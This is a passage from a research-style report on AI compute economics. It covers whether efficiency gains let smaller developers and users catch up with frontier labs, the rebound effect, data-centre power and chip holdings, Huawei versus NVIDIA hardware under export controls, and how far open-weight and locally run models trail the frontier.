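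Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only run models to catch up much faster. They assume that a user with a fixed budget per token can run a model nine times as large each year, based on the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices have fallen. Under their scaling law, training computation grows with the square of model size, so the computation used to train the best model the user can afford grows 81-fold a year. Better training algorithms raise this another 2.8-fold, so effective computation grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier. This growth slows once the user can afford the frontier model.

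By the same reasoning, a 200-fold fall in the cost of running models would let a user run one trained with 40,000 times as much computation. Efficiency could therefore help users far more than it helps small developers. But someone still has to train the larger model and make it available, and the user needs enough memory to hold it.

Evidence for the predicted convergence is limited. Gundlach and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the best score among models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best score overall. For training, they didn't know how much computation most developers had used, so they compared models by number of parameters. The gap measured this way seemed to be constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. For models with 7 billion parameters, their theory predicts that the gap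 will be widest around 2027, but in the data it was widest in 2023 and 2024.

It is also hard to say how much a small gap in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an ideal observer would need about 2.65 divided by the gap, in tokens of text, to tell which of two models predicts better with a 5% chance of error. The observer would need 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 220 after 20 years. They take this increase as a sign of convergence, but 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, and an observer who could tell two models apart from so little text might not consider them equivalent.

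Gundlach and colleagues themselves have two doubts about the formula. First, it has a floor because the models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models on text that other models generate and by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. These methods can teach skills beyond those in human writing, so the formula may not apply. Second, an important skill can have little effect on the average loss. For example, few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so learning arithmetic lowers a model's loss only slightly.

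### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), who include the earlier paper's three authors, revise this argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They now conclude that convergence depends on how one measures capability, and they illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI agents to write code.

One engineer checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so as all models improve, this engineer will see less difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other engineer wants to give the agent the longest task it can complete with a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so the more expensive model can keep its advantage indefinitely.

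The general rule concerns a measure P that depends on effective computation C. Suppose the frontier developer's computation grows by a factor of b each year and the small developer's by a smaller factor, a. Fogelson and colleagues ask whether this gap eventually goes to zero:

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If P has an upper bound, the gap closes, because both developers' scores approach the same highest value. If P has no upper bound, the result depends on how fast it grows. If P is log C, the frontier developer's score is t log b + log C₀ and the small developer's is t log a + log C₀, so the gap widens by the same amount every year. If P is log log C, the gap approaches the constant log(log b ÷ log a). For unbounded measures with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C.

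The function log log C grows extremely slowly. Squaring the amount of computation C, for example from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations, adds only 0.69 to it. An unbounded measure that grows even more slowly would barely rise over decades of progress, so in practice most useful unbounded measures will favour the biggest spender.

A single improvement can narrow the gap on one measure and widen it on another. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a model fails at each step with probability ε. The model completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the longest task it completes at least half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. Fogelson and colleagues argue that ε is roughly proportional to the loss above the floor, so halving ε takes about 90 times as much computation.

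The table applies this to the two sites, assuming the small site's model starts with a 1% chance of failing at each step.

| | Small site | Large site | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task, before | 90.4% | 96.6% | 6.2 points |
| Success on a 10-step task, after a 200-fold gain | 95.7% | 98.5% | 2.8 points |
| Longest task at 50% success, before | 69 steps | 202 steps | 133 steps |
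| Longest task at 50% success, after a 200-fold gain | 157 steps | 459 steps | 302 steps |

The gain more than halves the gap in accuracy but more than doubles the absolute gap in task length. The ratio of task lengths stays the same, since the large site's model can handle tasks 2.9 times as long before and after the gain.

Fogelson and colleagues make a similar comparison with data from METR, a research group that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For frontier models, this length doubled about every seven months. They assume that this continues and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. By their formulas, the frontier model's lead on one-hour tasks is about 33 percentage points at the start of 2027, 13 points in 2030 and less than a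 tenth of a point in 2040, but its lead in task length grows from about 8 hours in 2027 to about 310 hours in 2030. They present these as simplified estimates, not forecasts.

The choice of measure can matter in practice, as in chess. Programs can keep getting stronger relative to each other, perhaps for a very long time, but their chance of beating a human champion can't exceed 100%. A cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a supercomputer, though it still helps against other programs.

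Some dangerous capabilities also have a threshold beyond which further improvement matters less. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability. Once cheap models can do this, the greater ability of frontier models does little to reduce the danger. By the same reasoning, limiting a country's access to chips can delay such a capability but probably not prevent it, provided the country still benefits from some progress in hardware and algorithms.

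Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. That would give governments and developers some time to prepare, though less as computation gets cheaper. Stronger models might also help them build defences. In cybersecurity, for instance, a stronger model could find vulnerabilities before weaker ones can exploit them, but in biotechnology attackers may have an advantage that a better model can't overcome.

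### Assumptions the models cannot test

None of these models can show how much a gain in energy efficiency would lower the price of computation, because Pilz and colleagues treat hardware price-performance as a given function and the other two papers treat its growth as a fixed rate. If chipmakers price their chips by their value to the buyer, as Lockwood says NVIDIA tends to do, operations per dollar will rise more slowly than operations per joule, and the effect on access will be smaller.

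The models also can't show how widely developers will share algorithmic progress. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that large developers may keep their best methods secret, and they cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help more in larger training runs. Their theorem still guarantees convergence on bounded measures as long as some progress spreads, but it doesn't give a date, and the gap could widen for years first.

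Which measures matter most to customers is also an open question. If people will pay for ever longer tasks, revenue can fund ever larger training runs. If they mainly want reliable answers to ordinary questions, the leaders may run out of customers willing to pay for further improvement and eventually have to stop increasing their spending. Fogelson and colleagues call for more research on how revenue rises with computation. They also point out that some rewards, such as a contract for the best performer, go only to the top-ranked model. In that case, a gap too small to notice in ordinary use can still decide who gets paid.

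Two developers with identical models may still be far from equal, because one may be able to run many more copies. Fogelson and colleagues leave for future work what happens when a developer uses more computation to do more tasks rather than to do each task better. With the same model and chips, a one-gigawatt site can do 1,000 times as much work as a one-megawatt site. The same proportional gain in efficiency at both sites would increase their output but leave that ratio unchanged.

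## What large developers have done with better and worse chips

Economic models have to assume how much developers will spend, but records of the computing sites developers have built show what they did as chips became more efficient. US export controls have kept NVIDIA's best chips out of China, so it is also possible to compare developers with different chips. Neither kind of evidence comes from an experiment, so each has several possible explanations.

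### Bigger sites despite more efficient chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. It fits trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Each year, the speed of leading systems grew 2.5-fold, their power needs doubled, and their operations per joule rose 1.34-fold.

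Speed is power multiplied by efficiency, so logarithms show how much of the growth came from efficiency:

ln 1.34 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.32

Roughly a third of the growth therefore came from better efficiency, and the rest came from using more electricity. The 90% interval for the efficiency trend, 1.25 to 1.43, corresponds to a share of between 24% and 39%.

If developers had kept their systems at the same speed, these gains would have cut power use by about a quarter every year. Instead, the leading system's power use rose from 13 megawatts in 2019, for the US government's Summit, to about 300 megawatts in March 2025, for xAI's Colossus. Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit but only a little over twice as efficient.

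The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues had to estimate the power of many systems from the number and type of chips. More recent figures from Epoch AI give a similar or smaller share for better chips.

| Yearly growth | Computation | Power or cost | Gain from better chips | Share of growth from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 2.0 times (power) | 1.34 times | 32% |
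| Largest single site, since 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.3 times (power) | 1.43 times | 30% |
| OpenAI's total capacity, 2023–2025 | 4.1 times | 3.1 times (power) | 1.33 times | 20% |
| Frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | 3.5 times (cost) | 1.43 times | 22% |

The second row combines two trends: by Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. In the third row, Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's capacity from the company's power supply and the chips it probably used, so the gain reflects chip data sheets rather than a separate measurement. The last row, from Epoch AI's dashboard, compares operations with dollars. Training runs have grown faster than sites partly because developers also train for longer.

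Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is the largest known. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-4.5 next at about 4 × 10²⁶ and Grok 3 at 3 × 10²⁶. GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 but used only about a sixth as many operations. Developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025, so larger runs have probably taken place. Existing sites could support such runs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site's capacity in August 2026 at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks at 25% utilisation.

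Epoch AI's dashboard gives a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and lists it as the largest known site by computing capacity. The largest by power is New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the computing equipment there could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with 946 at Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

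### Who owns and uses the chips

By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operating stock at roughly 12 to 16 million, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. The five developers' total of about 6 million was roughly two fifths to half of that. Smaller developers, services that run open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements used much of the rest.

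Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity and Meta about a tenth, but both use much of it for purposes other than frontier models, and Google rents a lot of it to other companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first Colossus site and part of the second.

Better chips have not spread capacity more evenly. In 2025 the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of the operating stock at the end of that year. If the two had 20% and their combined capacity quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would reach 40% in about two and a half years.

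The share of AI supercomputer capacity held by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from 40% to 80%, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. These figures somewhat overstate the loss of access, because researchers can rent capacity from companies. Both groups could get more efficient chips, but companies, whose budgets were growing fast, expanded their capacity faster.

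### The rebound effect

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal power cheap enough for new purposes. This extra use is called the rebound effect. Whether it exceeds the saving from greater efficiency depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 2%.

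Suppose chips become n times as energy-efficient and the full cost of an operation falls n-fold as well. Then:

computation is multiplied by n^ε, and energy use by n^(ε − 1)

For a developer that uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year, a doubling of efficiency has these effects:

| Elasticity | Computation | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 71 gigawatt-hours |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 gigawatt-hours |
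| 2 | 4 times | 200 gigawatt-hours |

Energy use rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

The assumption that the whole cost falls n-fold matters. If electricity is 7% of the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, doubling efficiency lowers the price of an operation by only 3.5%. Energy use would then rise only if the elasticity of demand were above 19, which is implausible. Savings on electricity are therefore too small to explain the growth of AI's power use. Any large rebound has to come from chips that do more work for their price, or from developers with a fixed power supply who use every efficiency gain to do more computation.

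### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Epoch AI's data on chip sales, which allow a rough test, show that the 49% yearly rise in performance per dollar was uneven. The table divides the period since 2023 into two parts.

| | Performance per dollar | Spending per quarter | Computation bought per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06 times | $3.8 billion to $27 billion | 7.6 times |
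| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 2.4 times | $27 billion to $60 billion | 5.3 times |

Spending rose sevenfold in the first period, when a dollar bought hardly any more computation than before. Price could explain this only if the elasticity were above 30. A much better explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced companies that AI was worth buying chips for. In the second period, chips became much better value and spending grew more slowly. Those figures fit an elasticity of about 2 if nothing else increased demand, but something else probably did, which would make the true elasticity lower. Shortages could make it higher, because buyers may have wanted more chips than they could get.

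Two other comparisons also suggest that efficiency was not the main cause:

- The leading AI supercomputers owned by companies became 2.7 times as fast each year, while those of governments and universities became 1.9 times as fast, though both groups could buy chips from the same makers.
- The efficiency of the best conventional supercomputers has risen almost as fast as that of AI supercomputers, but the speed of the fastest conventional machine grew only 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023.

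Developers were using more computation while the price of renting it rose. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rental price of an AI chip went up by about 30% in early 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for capacity.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to investment. They describe a cycle in which money paid for better infrastructure, which produced more capable models, which attracted users and more money. Efficiency could have a larger effect through this cycle than through prices, since GPT-4 might have been too expensive to train on 2017 chips. The data can't show how large that effect was, but power use rose steeply even when computation was not getting cheaper, so most of the rise probably wasn't a rebound.

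### Whether demand has a limit

Efficiency gains have kept computing's electricity use nearly flat before. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that computation in the world's data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6%. Energy per computation therefore fell to about a sixth of its 2010 level. If costs fell as much, this fits an elasticity of demand for computation of almost exactly 1. Even in those years, the efficiency gains went into more computation rather than lower electricity use.

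Wiesner and colleagues conclude that demand for AI is "virtually unbounded", unlike demand for earlier services such as video, which eventually slowed because people have only so much time to watch. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, can use extra computation on any question by exploring more possible solutions. Developers can also train it on its own attempts at problems, so the supply of human writing no longer limits training. They also conclude that developers would reinvest efficiency gains even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times.

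This is a good argument that developers could use almost any amount of computation, but a weaker one that anyone will pay for it. Each improvement in a model takes more computation than the last, so at some point the next one will cost more than customers will pay. Wiesner and colleagues don't estimate where that point is, or an elasticity. They may be right that it is far off. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that customers still wanted much more.

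A shortage of money could stop the growth sooner than a lack of demand. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. For a while, OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they use most of those chips, quadrupling their capacity every year would require total spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

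Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. An Epoch AI case study of Anthropic still concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

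The computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since, by about 2.5-fold a year.

Opinions differ most about electricity. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues projected that the leading site of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, and they thought power would be the hardest of these to obtain. Epoch AI has since argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and found that developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years. The sites have kept to the trend so far. Doubling every year from 300 megawatts in March 2025 gives about 950 megawatts in November 2026, and the largest site had just passed that. If one place can't supply enough power, a developer could also spread a training run over several. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though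 it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

The value of efficiency depends on which of these limits a developer reaches first. Efficiency helps most when a developer is short of power. A developer that can't get enough chips gains nothing from a chip that uses less power but works no faster, and Chinese developers are much closer to that situation.

### Chinese and American hardware

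Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes up for slow chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared it with NVIDIA's GB200 rack of 72 chips. The power figures below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

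| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 rack | Huawei relative to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Speed (petaFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 times |
| Trillion FLOP per joule | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.43 times |

Huawei's system is faster than NVIDIA's, but it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Patel and colleagues estimate a slightly higher power draw for Huawei's system, which raises the gap to 2.5 times. Some of the extra power goes to the network, which needs 6,912 optical transceivers to join so many chips. Huawei's system also has 3.6 times the memory capacity of NVIDIA's and 2.1 times the memory speed, which helps it run large models.

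These are again peak figures, and Huawei's chips probably fall further below them in use. Epoch AI describes Huawei's software as far less mature than NVIDIA's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips.

NVIDIA's chips have also improved. The B300 performs 13.5 petaFLOPS at FP4 and Rubin performs 35, while Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs 2. The 950 uses less silicon than the 910C, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the 950, can't get the advanced machines it would need to match TSMC, and fits only about half as many transistors into the same area.

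Huawei is responding with still larger groups of chips, and plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026 and 15,488 a year later. Unlike the 72 chips in an NVIDIA rack, the chips in these systems can't all communicate with one another at full speed, so data travelling between distant chips may have to wait. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this matters.

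### What cheap electricity can offset

Domestic chips raised electricity bills for Chinese companies. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*, citing a Financial Times report, says that several complained to regulators about how much power chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon use. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded with subsidies. These cut energy bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that use domestic chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025).

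Electricity in these regions was already relatively cheap. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a national programme to move computing west for that reason, and reports that Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI projects under it. Trivium China (2025) sees the subsidies as an attempt to exploit one of China's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

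A rough calculation suggests that a subsidy of this size nearly cancels the extra cost of electricity. In the American cost model, electricity is 7% of the total. A site that used 2.3 times as much electricity per operation, with all other costs unchanged, would pay about 9% more in total. Halving its electricity price would reduce that increase to about 1%.

Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, a difference no electricity subsidy could make up. The two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar, so the Huawei chip may be reasonable value for producing text but poor value for training.

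The electricity subsidies also go mainly to large operators such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so they help big developers use inefficient chips but do little for small developers.

### What it cannot offset

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then inferred which chips were inside from records of Huawei's sales. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

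| Site | H100-equivalents | Power of computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 | 810 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,180 |

The figures for the first two sites come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 1*. Colossus 2, which uses only NVIDIA's B200 and B300, gets about 2.5 times as much capacity from each megawatt as Horinger. This agrees with the comparison of racks but is only weak confirmation of it, because Epoch AI used the efficiency of Huawei's chips in its estimate. Epoch AI also seems to have based the directory's cost figures on power rather than estimating them independently, since all three sites work out at about $38 million per megawatt.

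To match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, Huawei would need about 2.3 gigawatts and nearly 1.5 million chips. China could probably find the power, since Patel and colleagues say it has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has. Getting the chips would be much harder. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips of all kinds in 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 880,000 H100s, which is less than Colossus 2 already has. NVIDIA's production for the year is equal to about 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at about 25-fold.

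Huawei's fastest chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories are only starting to make in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that domestic supplies will be enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half will use slower memory, and most of the rest will use stockpiled foreign parts, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028.

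Shilov (2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad as demand in China outstrips supply. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how fast Huawei can make them. The site could eventually draw around a gigawatt. At 8-bit precision, the chips would equal about 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek intends to run its models on them and has no plans to use them for training.

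Abundant power therefore makes up for most of the cost of inefficient chips but does very little to relieve the chip shortage. This conclusion is fairly secure for hardware, but the record of Chinese AI models is harder to interpret.

### Why Chinese models trail by less than Chinese chips

Epoch AI judges Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind NVIDIA's, while the best Chinese models are only some months behind their American rivals. Chinese developers have not relied on Chinese chips alone, so the smaller gap between models does not show that efficient chips matter little.

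Many Chinese developers train on NVIDIA hardware. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can also use data centres in other countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government has told technology companies to use their NVIDIA hardware only in overseas operations. A Chinese company may therefore develop a model without using Chinese power or Chinese chips.

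Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also narrows the gap. A developer that distills an American model gets some of the benefit of the computation used to train it. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Either way, a small gap between models is weak evidence of what hardware their developers used.

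There is some evidence that training on domestic chips can work. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If those chips were as fast as the 910C and ran at 25% utilisation, they could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, around 15% of what Grok 4 took. Horinger could perform about a third of Grok 4's total. Inefficient chips evidently don't prevent Chinese developers from training a large model, but the shortage limits how many such runs and experiments they can carry out while also serving their customers.

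American policy could affect how clean the comparison is. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million NVIDIA H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the exports would be equivalent to three million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

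Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, a Chinese developer could use NVIDIA's chips overseas without importing them. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that forecast is right, cheap electricity in China is a poor substitute for access to efficient chips overseas, at least while Huawei can't make enough chips of its own.

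## What smaller users can run: evidence from open models and local hardware

Most people and firms never train a large model, so their access to advanced AI depends on the quality of the models they can download or rent and the cost of running them.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models matched what closed models had achieved four months earlier, on average. Epoch AI's previous study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

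The four-month figure depends on a lenient test: Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the delay is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

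Some narrower tests show longer delays. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model trailed by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and open models trailed by about 7 months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber delay at 4 to 7 months. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. Both facts suggest the true delay is longer than the index shows.

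It's hard to say whether the delay is shrinking. On a combined score from SemiAnalysis, open models overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI released it, but took only seven months to come close to GPT-4o. However, Epoch AI's estimate of the average delay has risen slightly since 2025, so the period of fastest catching up may already be over.

A short delay can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By that June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

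### What fits on one graphics card

The best open models are too big for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the delay for models that fit on a single gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500. It calculated the memory a model needs as:

memory = 0.54 bytes × parameters + 6.6 GiB for the cache + 2 GiB for other software

The figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter assumes that the user compresses the parameters to about 4 bits each. The card has 29.8 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. The previous card, the RTX 4090, has 24 gigabytes and room for about 27 billion.

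| Test | What it measures | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score | 6.3 months |

In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

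The longest delay, 12 months, is on LM Arena, the only test in which users choose the questions. Developers may tune small models more closely to standard benchmarks, so 12 months is probably a better guide to everyday use than 7. But small models were gaining about 125 points a year on LM Arena and frontier models about 80, so the gap was closing.

The study also assumes conversations of only 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for a single answer. An answer that long would increase the cache to about 15 GiB and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

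The delay may have changed since the study, and Epoch AI has not listed a newer version. Developers of open models have kept making their largest models bigger. The parameters of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s.

Epoch AI gives three reasons for the short delay: open developers have scaled up their models about as fast as closed ones, distillation works well, and graphics cards have improved. Memory is the only property of the cards that its calculation uses, and energy per operation doesn't affect which models fit.

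### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how much models and chips have contributed to local AI. They tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, on eight kinds of chip for laptops, workstations and data centres. They used about a million queries, including 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and about 38,000 questions from two academic benchmarks.

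For questions with a known answer, they checked whether the model's answer matched it. For chat, another model compared the answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, and they counted a win or a tie as a success. They then divided average accuracy by average power:

intelligence per watt = share of queries answered successfully ÷ watts used

The table shows the best local model and machine identified for each year. The last row gives the power in watts, calculated by dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt.

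| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Machine | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Successful answers | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |
| Implied power (W) | 293 | 271 | 171 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. These factors match the table, where accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell by a factor of 1.7. Better chips therefore reduced power use but did not raise the share of queries that a local machine could answer.

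The chips look more important when measured by accuracy per joule, which also accounts for how long an answer takes. This measure rose 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from chips, but the split may overstate the chips' contribution. The M4 Max has the slowest memory of any machine in the main study, and memory speed usually limits how fast a lone user gets an answer. Some of the extra speed probably came from the model, since gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, compared with about 12.9 billion for Mixtral.

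More memory was the hardware change that widened access. At 4 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b takes about 60 gigabytes. It fits in the M4 Max's 128 gigabytes but not in the Quadro's 24, and more efficient arithmetic on the Quadro would not change that.

The paper's headline figure, that local models can handle 88.7% of queries, assumes that a perfect system sends each query to whichever local model will answer it best. The best single model handled 71.3%. Local models did better at chat than at reasoning, where the best one answered 64.9% of the main set of problems. The main results cover single questions, not the long sequences of steps that agents carry out.

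Local chips are still less efficient than data-centre chips. Running the same model for one user at a time, NVIDIA's B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max. Batching 64 requests multiplied a data-centre chip's accuracy per joule by a further 11 to 20. If both advantages apply in full, the data centre gets roughly 18 to 46 times as much accuracy per joule.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculate that sending easy queries to small models on local machines could cut energy use by 64% compared with sending every query to Qwen3-235B in a data centre, even if the system that chooses between models is right only 80% of the time. As they acknowledge, most of the saving comes from using smaller models, and a data centre could run those in batches too.

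### Running Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to separate blocks called experts. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 experts, and about 104 billion parameters in all. The next token may need different experts, so a fast system has to keep all of them in memory. At 3.125 bits per parameter, the rate of Rubin's most compact storage mode, they would take up:

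2.8 × 10¹² × 3.125 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.1 terabytes

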